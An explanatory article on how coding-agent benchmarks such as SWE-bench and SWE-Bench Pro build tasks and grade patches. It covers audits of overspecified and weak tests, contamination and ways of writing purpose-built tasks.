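# Designing coding-agent benchmarks that grade behaviour rather than match reference patches

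## What a coding-agent benchmark consists of

A coding agent is a language model together with the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. A coding-agent benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks for such agents, with an automatic way to check whether an agent's change to a program does what someone asked for. AI companies quote the scores when they release a model. OpenAI writes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that it also considers such scores when making decisions about safety and deployment. Usually nobody reads the agent's code before the score comes out, so the automatic check has to be right on its own.

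*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that many later benchmarks follow. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss code. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature writes an issue there, and a developer may respond with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Careful developers include tests, which are short programs that run the software and check its results. Each SWE-bench task is built from an issue that a pull request has resolved. The issue is the problem to solve, the developer's change is the reference solution, and the developer's tests are used to grade submitted solutions.

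### The parts of one task

One SWE-bench task comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers that can read tables in a text format called QDP. A user reported that Astropy crashed on a file containing the line `read serr 1 2`. Astropy recognised the command only in capitals, whereas the QDP program ignores case. The request consists of the text of that report and any comments posted on the issue before the developer saved a first version of the fix. SWE-bench leaves out later comments, which might give the solution away.

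The agent starts from the base commit, the saved version of the code on which the developer built the fix. It also needs an environment with the right version of Python and the libraries that Astropy depended on at the time. Current benchmarks package this environment as a container, an isolated copy of an operating system with the software already installed, so the code runs the same on any machine. A badly installed environment can make a test fail regardless of what the agent wrote, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists unreliable environments among the faults of the original SWE-bench.

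Each task also has a reference solution, one known correct patch, which many authors call the "gold patch". A patch is the set of lines that a solution adds, changes or removes. The reference patch for the QDP bug changes two lines. One change makes the pattern that recognises commands ignore case. The other does the same for `NO`, which marks a missing value in a QDP file, although the user who reported the bug had not mentioned it.

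Jimenez and colleagues sorted the tests by running the developer's test files twice, once without the fix and once with it. Tests that failed without the fix and passed with it became the evaluation tests, which the data files label `FAIL_TO_PASS`. Tests that passed both times became the regression tests, or `PASS_TO_PASS`, which catch patches that break existing behaviour. The Astropy task has one evaluation test and eight regression tests, compared with one and 51 in a typical SWE-bench task.

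Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the agent receives the code before the fix and the text of the issue. It does not see the reference solution or the developer's new tests.

A run is one complete attempt by one agent at one task. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and prompt and runs it on the tasks. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) instead call the software around the model the "agent scaffold" and use "harness" for the machinery that launches agents and checks the outcome. This software can change scores considerably. Brand and Denain cite GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scored 23% with one harness and 33.2% with another. A score therefore describes a model and a harness together. To let people compare models alone, the maintainers of SWE-bench publish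 a ranking in which every model uses the same minimal harness.

### From patch to verdict

Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, attempted the QDP task in Jimenez and colleagues' experiments. The researchers gave it the issue and the files that the reference solution edits, and asked for a patch. The model could not run anything, so it was hardly an agent by later standards. It found the pattern that recognises the commands and changed it from capitals to lower case.

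Grading a patch in the original SWE-bench takes five steps:

1. Reset the code to the base commit and install it in the environment.
2. Add the developer's hidden tests.
3. Apply the agent's patch. If it does not fit, try to repair it by trimming surplus context lines and recalculating the line numbers. If it still does not fit, the task scores zero.
4. Run the test files and keep the log.
5. Read off a result for each test. Every evaluation test and every regression test must appear in the log and pass. A missing test counts as a failure.

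Claude 2's patch failed the evaluation test and some of the existing tests. The user wanted Astropy to accept commands in either uppercase or lowercase, but the patch made it accept only lowercase, which broke the uppercase commands it could already read.

Regression tests catch a fair number of patches like this. When Claude 2 received the right files, 136 of its patches passed every evaluation test, but 26 of those broke something else, so 110 counted as resolved.

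The score is the percentage of tasks resolved, with no partial credit for passing most of a task's tests. The reports described in SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* distinguish patches that failed their tests from those the grader could not test, for instance because the patch was empty or the container never started. Anyone can check that the reference solution passes by running it through the same procedure, using the command in SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*. Shayanfar and colleagues point out that "resolved" means only that the benchmark accepted the run. It does not establish that the project's maintainers would accept the patch, or that the tests cover all the behaviour that matters.

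### How the reference solution gets into the verdict

Benchmarks of this kind rarely compare the agent's patch with the reference patch line by line. None of the five steps above examines the text of the reference solution, so a patch that looks quite different from it can pass.

Claude 2 solved a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, with a different fix from the developer's. One of the library's models crashed on true/false data. The developer fixed the bug by passing an extra argument to a checking function that the code already called, while Claude 2 wrote a new conversion function. Jimenez and colleagues thought Claude 2's solution was clumsier, but it passed. Such differences are still common with much stronger models. Shayanfar and colleagues looked at the 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved across five benchmarks, and found that its patches were larger than the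 reference solutions on one benchmark and smaller on another.

The reference patch affects grading indirectly, through the tests. The developer who wrote the patch normally wrote the tests too, in the same pull request, to confirm that this particular fix worked. The tests can therefore check for incidental choices the developer made.

Sometimes the tests require a specific name that the request doesn't give. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a helper function, `get_annotation`, that the developer invented for the fix. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out tasks whose tests call newly created functions, reasoning that even a human developer could not guess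 the names, but their filter missed this task.

A test may also require a message with specific wording. In another scikit-learn task, a user asked why a `copy` setting had no effect. The evaluation test requires the software to warn that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words the developers agreed on while discussing the pull request. The agent never sees that discussion, and OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible. Tests can also depend on the structure of the reference patch. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a common failure in which a model submits a valid solution whose classes and methods do not match the ones the tests call.

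Tests from a pull request can be behavioural, meaning that they use the software through its public interface and check only results that a user could observe. For example, in a task from SymPy, an algebra library, a user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The test calls `kernS` on that expression and checks that it returns the right expression, so any working fix passes, however the agent wrote it.

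A grader can go wrong in two directions:

| | Patch passes | Patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Solution is correct** | Right verdict | False rejection |
| **Solution is incorrect** | False acceptance | Right verdict |

False rejections often come from overspecified tests, which require a detail that the task neither states nor implies. False acceptances come from weak tests, which let an incorrect or incomplete solution pass.

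The two errors push the score in opposite directions, but even when they nearly cancel out, they can shrink the gap between agents. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects a tenth of correct solutions and wrongly accepts a tenth of incorrect ones. An agent that truly solves 60 tasks in 100 scores 54 + 4 = 58, which is close to correct even though ten of the verdicts are wrong. An agent that truly solves 70 scores 63 + 3 = 66, so the gap between the two shrinks from ten points to eight.

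Grading errors may also affect some agents more than others. OpenAI found signs that models that had seen a task in training were more likely to pass it, because they had learned details that the tests required but the request omitted. An overspecified test can therefore fail an agent that solved the problem while passing one that remembered those details.

### From SWE-bench to purpose-written tasks

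Before 2023, the usual coding benchmarks, such as HumanEval, consisted mostly of self-contained problems that took a few lines to solve. SWE-bench gave the model a whole code base, averaging 438,000 lines. To build it, Jimenez and colleagues started from about 93,000 pull requests and kept 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Claude 2, the best model in their main comparison, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

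OpenAI suspected that flaws in the benchmark caused some of the remaining failures. In August 2024, it worked with SWE-bench's creators to release SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of 500 tasks. Three software developers reviewed each of 1,699 original tasks, and a task was removed if any of them reported a serious problem, which eliminated about 68% of the tasks. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of that rise may come from an easier mix of tasks, but OpenAI also found that scores rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

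The data company Scale AI followed with SWE-Bench Pro in 2025. It has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, and its reference solutions are much larger, averaging 107 lines across four files. Deng and colleagues still took their tests from the projects' own histories, and human reviewers dropped irrelevant or overly broad ones. To reduce false rejections, they mainly changed the request, adding a list of requirements to each task and, where the tests depend on particular function or class names, those names. This is fairer to the agent but gives away part of the design. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their results measure how well a model carries out a detailed specification, not how well it copes with a vague one.

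OpenAI gave up on both benchmarks in 2026, after audits found faulty tasks in each. At the end of the second audit, in July, it called for benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically to test models. Some already existed, including DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE's makers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted them to the projects concerned. A hand-written program grades each task by observable behaviour. In November, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduced another 100 tasks by practising engineers. These have the same parts as the Astropy task: a request, an environment, a reference solution and a grader. But each task's author writes the grader from the request, and the reference solution is used only to check the grader and help reviewers.

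## How tests taken from the original fix misjudge other solutions

SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro use tests that a developer wrote for one fix to judge any fix an agent writes. During 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to measure how often these tests pass wrong fixes or fail correct ones. Some had engineers or language models read the tasks, while others changed the tests and regraded old patches. They found many errors of both kinds, but they disagree about how common the errors are and whether they change which agent scores highest.

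### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, so it selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

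The February 2026 audit concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the request, which made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. In 49 of them, tests that OpenAI called narrow enforced particular implementation details. In another 26, tests it called wide checked for functionality that the request never mentioned. The other seven had miscellaneous faults. The post's opening summary attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions, but the breakdown clearly supports that only for the narrow and wide groups, which make up 54.3% of the 138 tasks.

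The Pylint task whose tests import the unmentioned `get_annotation` helper belongs to the narrow group. A user wanted pyreverse, which draws class diagrams from code, to show declared types, for example `a : String`. The test file imports the helper before any of its tests, so if the agent's code doesn't define that name, none of the tests can run, however good the diagrams are.

OpenAI's example of a wide test is the SymPy task `sympy-18199`. The function `nthroot_mod` solves for numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user noticed that the function leaves out the solution zero when *p* divides *a* exactly. For instance, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0 in its answers. The developer's pull request fixed this bug and two other reported issues, and its tests cover all three. The tests are sound for that pull request, but the agent receives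 the text of only one issue. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 struggled with them. Tests that reject correct solutions make a task harder to pass, so this sample was likely to contain a higher share of faulty tasks than the whole benchmark. Across all 500 tasks, at least 82 are faulty, or 16.4%. The audit did not cover the other 362. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests can be passed, but they might still reject a correct solution that o3 never wrote, or accept incorrect ones. An audit that selects tasks a model fails is unlikely to find tests that are too weak, because weak tests let incorrect solutions pass.

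The audit also found a case where a model passed an overspecified test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the request does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model had apparently learned this from the release notes or similar material.

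OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark's tasks, for up to 15 turns each. Each model could reproduce the reference patch or the exact wording of the request for some tasks. This contamination and the faulty tests led OpenAI to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

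That recommendation lasted five months. The top score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the requests, the tests and the models' attempts.

OpenAI reviewed the 286 tasks in two ways. In the first, agents with access to each code base ran tests, inspected files and studied the failed attempts. They repeated this several times per task before a researcher made the final decision. OpenAI judged 200 tasks broken this way, or 27.4% of the public set. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI gives the overall figure as about 30%.

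It sorted the faults into four types:

- **Overly strict tests** enforce implementation details that the request does not specify. These are the narrow tests of the earlier audit.
- **Underspecified requests** leave out something that the tests check and that a reader could not reasonably infer. This replaces the earlier category of wide tests.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
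- **Misleading requests** point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The engineers often saw more than one fault in the same task. They chose low-coverage tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Low coverage is probably the easiest fault to miss, since a patch that wrongly passes leaves no failure to investigate.

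Neither review examined the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so both percentages count all of those as sound. But both are percentages of the full public set, unlike the 59.4% from February. OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published its findings without its verdict on each task. Other researchers cannot check the verdicts or recalculate scores on the remaining tasks.

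### Names that the agent has to guess

Expert review on this scale is expensive, but a program can do much of the reviewing for one kind of fault. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) calls it a specification-oracle gap. The specification is the text that the agent receives. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides if a result is correct, which here means the tests. A gap exists when an agent can't pass the tests without information that the specification never states, such as the name of a constant, the location of a module or the exact wording of a message.

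Ding's audit examines test code in five programming languages without running it. For every test that counts towards the score, it finds and classifies each name, path and literal value the test depends on. On examples Ding had held back for checking, 89.2% of the gaps the audit reported were real, and it found 92.9% of the real gaps.

Ding applied the audit to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded tasks, called milestones, and 35 published runs. In 25 of the milestones, at least one test depends on a name or path that the agent was not told and could not infer. Build units, the portions of a project that compile together, failed in 80.6% of runs when they had such a dependency, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one.

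A gap of 32 percentage points is large, but it doesn't prove that the missing names caused the failures. Changes that introduce new names may also be bigger and harder, and it is difficult to match units perfectly on that. To rule out difficulty as a cause, Ding took the reference solution, which passes, and withheld a single hidden name from it. The unit's tests then failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases. One wrong guess about a name is therefore nearly always enough to fail a unit, however good the rest of the code is.

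### Asking whether a correct fix could fail

Other cases of overspecification take more judgement. If a user asks the agent to stop a function from crashing, and the test expects one particular return value, somebody has to decide whether another value would have been just as reasonable. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, make that decision.

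Each model reads the request and the tests, but does not see the code base or the reference solution. It has to imagine competent developers who work on the project and have read the request, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Would every correct fix that they might reasonably write pass the evaluation tests? The model answers on a scale from 1 to 4, which Aggarwal and Hu illustrate with invented examples:

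| Score | What the tests check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviour that the request describes | Clearing a queue leaves items behind. The test clears a queue and checks that it is empty. |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer | 2.5 rounds to 2 when it should round to 3. The test also tries −2.5. |
| 3 | One observable choice among several valid ones | An unknown export format should give a clear error. The test requires one exact message. |
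| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix | Saving a user with an emoji in the name crashes. The test calls a private helper function and expects a question mark in place of the emoji. |

A task counts as overspecified only if both models score it 3 or 4. Aggarwal and Hu tested this rule on 206 labelled tasks that they had not used to develop the prompt. Human audits had identified 112 of these as overspecified, and the models flagged 100 of them, or 89%. The other 94 were supposedly fine, and the models wrongly flagged four, or 4%.

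These results are good, but they cover only clear cases. A task counted as fine only if all three of OpenAI's original reviewers had approved it and at least 90% of the top 30 submissions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had solved it, with patches that differed from one another. Nobody knows how often the models wrongly flag borderline tasks, or any SWE-Bench Pro tasks, since Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks they could safely call fine. The four errors are also debatable, because in each the models had pointed to a choice that the request does leave open, such as the order of a list, and nearly all the agents had happened to choose what the tests expect.

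The models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). The 23% figure is plausible next to OpenAI's minimum of 16.4%. The 35% figure is striking because SWE-Bench Pro includes lists of requirements and names meant to prevent this fault.

The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solve 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest. Part of the reason is that flagged tasks tend to be harder. The models flagged 13% of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers thought would take a developer less than 15 minutes, and 58% of those they thought would take over an hour. But among tasks of similar difficulty, the gap is still more than 50 percentage points. The models also flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solves, which suggests that most of the benchmark's remaining unsolved tasks have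 unfair tests.

### Loosening the tests and grading again

A low success rate doesn't show that the failed patches were correct, though. To check whether they were, Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests and regraded the patches. They collected the top 30 submissions' failed patches on flagged tasks and kept those that failed only evaluation tests, since a patch that breaks existing behaviour has other problems. This left 2,186 patches on 108 tasks.

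Claude Opus 5.5 then edited each task's tests. Its instructions were to loosen the tests only on points the request leaves open, and to decline if it thought they were fair. It saw the reference solution and the two models' criticisms, but none of the agents' patches. Aggarwal and Hu accepted its edits only if at least one evaluation test still failed on the unfixed code, and the reference solution and other patches that had passed before still passed. Claude produced acceptable edits for 93 tasks and declined the other 15.

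With the loosened tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed. Some of these were for another Pylint task, in which a user asked for Pylint to stop storing data in a folder directly under the home directory and to follow a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share/`. The original test requires the cache directory instead, and none of the top 30 submissions passed it. Once the test allowed other sensible locations, all 30 patches passed, including one that used exactly the location the user had named.

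Making any test easier will let some failed patches pass. Aggarwal and Hu measured this effect with a control group of 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. They told Claude that the tests were fine but that it had to loosen one requirement anyway. In this forced control, 120 of 417 failed patches (29%) passed, and 96 of those came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read a few of the newly passing patches from each of the five. In four of the tasks, these patches fixed the reported problem but missed a closely related case, which means Claude had mostly weakened fair tests.

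The same can happen on flagged tasks, so 61% is an upper bound on the share of correct patches. A patch that passes a loosened test could still be wrong in the part the test no longer checks. The acceptance rules do little to prevent this, because a test can fail on the unfixed code and pass on the reference solution while still accepting many wrong patches. For example, Pylint's loosened test would accept a patch that stores data in `/tmp/pylint`, although nothing in the request supports that location.

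Claude was also one of the two models that originally flagged the tasks, so the regrading is not an independent check on the flags. Still, the difference between 61% and 29% is hard to explain unless many of the original tests were rejecting correct work. Without the criticisms or an instruction to loosen anything, Claude left all 79 control tasks unchanged but loosened the tests on 82 of the 108 flagged tasks, and 49% of the failed patches then passed.

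Counting all the newly passing patches as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each submission's total, or up to 12 percentage points. The forced control adds only two to six tasks.

### Wrong patches that pass

The studies of weak tests, by contrast, suggest that scores should be lower. Weak tests are easier to demonstrate, because a single input on which an accepted patch misbehaves is enough to expose one.

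In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests for SWE-bench tasks. They ran these on the reference solution and on agents' patches that had already passed, and when the two behaved differently, two of the researchers investigated why. One task from Seaborn, a charting library, required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in its inputs, *x* and *y*. The developer's test removes values from both at the same positions. One agent's patch passed this test but stopped with an error when only *x* had a missing value, so it did not do what the user asked.

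The new tests revealed 26 tasks with weak tests in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had produced 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 (15.7%) were wrong. Yu and colleagues also found errors in how SWE-bench extracts test results from its logs. In one Django task, a test's record takes up two lines, and the extraction program recorded the text "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Correcting the program exposed more wrongly accepted patches. In all, they found 345 such patches across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of 300 tasks.

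A later study with the same first author reports a much bigger problem. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified in two stages:

1. A language model writes new tests for each task and removes details that are specific to the reference solution. The system then works out which lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model writes further tests for any of those lines that no test has run.
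2. A model makes subtly altered versions of the reference solution that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version is relevant to the request and whether it behaves the same as the reference. If a version behaves differently but passes the strengthened tests, a model writes a test to reject it. If a version behaves the same but fails, a model loosens the test responsible.

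This strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 submissions that had previously passed. The leading submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. On a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the method strengthened the tests for about the same proportion, so harder tasks do not seem to come with better tests.

The main example in Yu and colleagues leaves some doubt about how many of those 2,184 patches are really wrong. The task asks for Django to pass the password through an environment variable when it starts PostgreSQL's command-line program. Environment variables have to be text. The developer's fix converts the password to text first, while 25 agent patches leave it unchanged, which works unless somebody has set the password as a number rather than a string. The original test uses only the password `secret`, but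 the strengthened test uses a number and rejects all 25 patches.

The request, at least as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, and the new test enforces a detail of the reference solution. Handling numeric passwords may be part of doing the job properly, but somebody looking for overspecified tests might flag this one. The method treats the reference solution as the definition of correct behaviour. Both stages try to loosen tests that are too specific, but models make those decisions, whereas people reviewed the disagreements for UTBoost. The true share of wrong patches among those that pass is therefore probably below 19.78%. UTBoost's count of 26 weak tasks is probably too low, because it came from an older model and UTBoost could only expose a weak test if some agent had already submitted a patch that the new tests caught.

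Aggarwal and Hu also describe PatchDiff, a technique by Wang, Pradel and Liu that generates tests on which an agent's patch and the reference solution behave differently. According to *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), that team's comparisons and manual analysis confirm that a patch can pass a benchmark's tests without being correct. However, a difference in behaviour needs further investigation, because two correct solutions can differ wherever the request doesn't specify what the code should do.

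Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances partly cancel out in a submission's score. Across the top 30 submissions, Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests add an average of 44 solved tasks per submission, and SWE-ABS's strengthened tests remove an average of 73. The two lists of submissions differ slightly, and both numbers are probably too high. Taken at face value, they mean that a typical submission loses 29 tasks overall, or about six percentage points, although the grader misjudged its solutions to nearly a quarter of the 500 tasks.

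### Whether the rankings change

Many people use a leaderboard only to see which agent is better, and errors that affect all agents equally would hardly matter to them. Studies seem to disagree about whether the errors change rankings. Ding found that SWE-Milestone's ranking is robust to removing the affected tests. Aggarwal and Hu found that 28 of the top 30 submissions would change rank if all the newly passing patches counted. SWE-ABS led to 30 rank changes in a top 30, and UTBoost led to 11 among 45 submissions.

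Much of this conflict comes from counting rank changes without asking how big they are. The top 30 submissions in Aggarwal and Hu's study originally solved between 353 and 396 tasks each, with many ties, so almost any change to the grading will make some of them swap places. In their published scores, six of the top seven submissions stay in the top seven after regrading, and the bottom six are the same six as before. The middle changes more, with one submission falling from 14th place to 24th and another rising from 23rd to 14th.

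The UTBoost result deserves even less weight because the new ranking also reflects the corrected reading of the logs. On SWE-bench Verified, that correction exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches, while the new tests caught 92. At the top of the table, the only change was that a lead of 0.8 percentage points became a tie.

None of the revised rankings is correct either, because Aggarwal and Hu adjust only for tests that are too strict, and SWE-ABS adjusts mainly for tests that are too weak. The evidence supports trusting large differences between agents on these benchmarks and ignoring small ones.

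A stable ranking could hide two effects of the affected tests. Ding found that they shift scores within individual code bases and favour agents that reproduce the names in the original project, which some models may remember from training.

### Repairing the tests

Someone who finds an overspecified test can either loosen the test or tell the agent what it requires. Both have side effects.

SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a 2026 revision by Zheng, Shang and colleagues, shows how often tests need loosening. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the project collected 119 tasks, out of 731 public ones, that people had reported as faulty, and revised 102 of them. It revised 75 because a narrow test enforced a particular string, type, order or treatment of boundary cases that the request did not specify. The public reports probably missed many other faulty tasks. When Aggarwal and Hu ran their two models on the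 other 656 tasks, they flagged 31%.

Loosening a test risks letting wrong patches through, as the forced control showed. Grading real patches before and after the repair helps catch this. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 202 tasks in less common programming languages, includes two such comparisons. In the first, the original test rejected three patches by Claude Opus because they did not copy a choice about normalising data in the reference solution. All three passed the repaired test, which still enforced the requirement stated in the request. In the second, the original tests covered only some of the error types listed in the request, and an incomplete patch passed. The repaired tests checked the rest, and the patch failed.

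Giving the agent more information, as SWE-Bench Pro did from the beginning, can reveal part of the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), another revision of the same benchmark, treats this as a separate defect. Its first audit used an agent to look for six patterns, including tests that need something the request leaves out and requests that contain details copied from the tests or the solution. A second audit ran four combinations of model and harness on every task and had a language model decide whether the agent or the task caused each failure.

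The different projects' totals for the 731 public tasks are far apart, partly because they count different things:

| Who counted | Tasks | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro Verified | 102 | Tasks revised after public reports |
| OpenAI, agent-assisted review | 200 | Broken tasks |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 | Broken tasks |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 258 | Tasks with overspecified tests |
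| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 480 | Tasks repaired or removed for any defect |

The 480 tasks that needed repair are 66% of the benchmark, which shows how much work it takes to turn inherited tests into a dependable grader. The figure is not an estimate of broken tasks, because a task can need repair and still give useful verdicts. The revision kept 642 tasks.

Gaps between the request and the tests seem to depend heavily on how a benchmark's makers write the requests. Ding ran the static audit on four more benchmarks and found gaps in a third or more of the tasks where the request was release notes or a language model's summary, but in almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to go with their tests. Screening may remove missing names more easily than arbitrary choices of behaviour, however, since Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified after it had been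 through a large human review.

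## Choosing a code base and writing the task

Many of the faults in inherited tests begin when a benchmark's makers choose a change and decide what to tell the agent about it. They can take finished changes from a project's history with the original requests, rewrite those requests, or ask engineers to create new tasks. New tasks suit behavioural grading best, because the author can write the request and the tests to match each other, but they also take the most work.

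### Mining finished changes

Mining scales well because a program can do nearly all of it. Jimenez and colleagues kept only merged pull requests that resolved an issue, changed the test files and supplied at least one evaluation test. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) started from about 580,000 candidates and produced 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. Nobody checks these tasks one by one. An agent works out how to install each project, and a program runs the tests three times to remove those with inconsistent results. A task stays only if three language models all judge its issue clear enough to work from.

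Badertdinov and colleagues built this collection to train agents, which takes far more tasks than a benchmark needs. Weak screening matters more in a benchmark, where one faulty task in a hundred can move the score by a percentage point.

Mined tasks are realistic in that somebody reported a real bug and a developer fixed it. But OpenAI points out that people wrote these issues and pull requests to work with each other, often over long discussions, so the description, merged code and tests don't always fit together as one task. Bug reports also cover a narrow range of what people ask agents to do. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) draws on 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used agents in JetBrains programming tools. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages, and in those, people also asked questions about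 the code, planned, reviewed and refactored, switching between these activities as they went. Newly written tasks usually have the same limitation, because they also tend to consist of one request and one change.

Contamination is the hardest problem to fix, because the solution has been public from the start. In one test, OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the ID of a Django task, and the model reproduced details of the issue and the reference patch, including the corrected pattern for valid usernames.

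### Rewriting the requests

The requirements and names that SWE-Bench Pro adds to its mined tasks can be very detailed. Deng and colleagues give an example from Open Library, a website that catalogues books. The problem statement, rewritten in the style of an issue, asks for Google Books as a fallback source when Amazon has no data on a book. Some requirements describe behaviour, such as logging a warning and skipping a book if Google Books returns several results for it. Others specify how to implement the change. The agent must add `google_books` to a tuple called `STAGED_SOURCES` in a particular file, and write a function called `stage_from_google_books` in another. These requirements come close to a plan for the patch, although Deng and colleagues maintain that the requirements never include specific code.

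Deng and colleagues also tested agents without the additions, giving them only the problem statement. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. That is probably much of the explanation, but the requirements also tell the agent which cases to handle, so an agent without them may write an incomplete solution. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

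Because added requirements change the task, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends reporting where they came from and when they were added. Sometimes the original text needs cutting instead. *Longtail-SWE*, which also starts from existing changes, hid implementation hints that appeared in 56 of its 202 task descriptions during its audit.

Rewriting does not reduce contamination, because the original fix is still public. Deng and colleagues chose public projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. They hoped this would discourage companies from training on the projects' code. However, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* acknowledges that the public fixes are older than the models it evaluates, so the models may have memorised them.

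FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, uses both mined and new tasks. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the maintainers of 36 projects chose work that had taken several pull requests or wrote their own requests, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's because Lu and colleagues think current models need much less guidance.

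### Writing new tasks

DeepSWE's purpose-written tasks span 91 active open-source projects and five programming languages, according to Epoch AI. Agents have no internet access during a run and, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page, never see the program that grades them.

The main objection to new tasks is that nobody needed the change. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) argues that tasks invented by experts can be well designed and still differ from what engineers in companies have to do. Real-SWE instead uses private code licensed from companies and problems that their engineers work on. These tasks are realistic and their solutions aren't on the public internet, but there are only ten.

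The benchmarks differ enormously in scale:

| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Tasks | Code bases | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench V2 | Mined | 32,079 | 3,617 | No check of individual tasks |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Mined, then rewritten | 1,865 | 41 | People rewrite requests and review tests |
| FrontierCode | Chosen or written by maintainers | 150 | 36 | Over 40 hours per task |
| DeepSWE | New | 113 | 91 | A hand-written grader for each task |
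| ExpertCrowd-SWE | New | 100 | 87 | Author, draft reviewer and senior engineer |

Spreading tasks over many code bases keeps an agent from scoring well just because it handles one project well. Deng and colleagues capped each project at 100 tasks for this reason. But every extra project needs its own working environment. Badertdinov and colleagues work out the installation steps once per project and reuse them, which saves little when most projects supply only one task.

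### How ExpertCrowd-SWE's authors work

In the procedure Vrdoljak and colleagues describe, engineers from Toptal, a network of freelance experts, write tasks for code they know well. Thirty-nine engineers took part, and 17 of them wrote the final 100 tasks.

An author begins with a short draft that contains three things:

- the code base and the exact commit from which the agent will start
- the request, written as a ticket, which is how teams assign work to an engineer
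- a grading plan that lists the checks and marks the ones that must pass.

The author builds nothing until a reviewer approves the draft. Reviewers send back drafts that are unreadable, prescribe an implementation, have no grading plan or rely only on an AI judge. They also send back any problem that the author hasn't solved.

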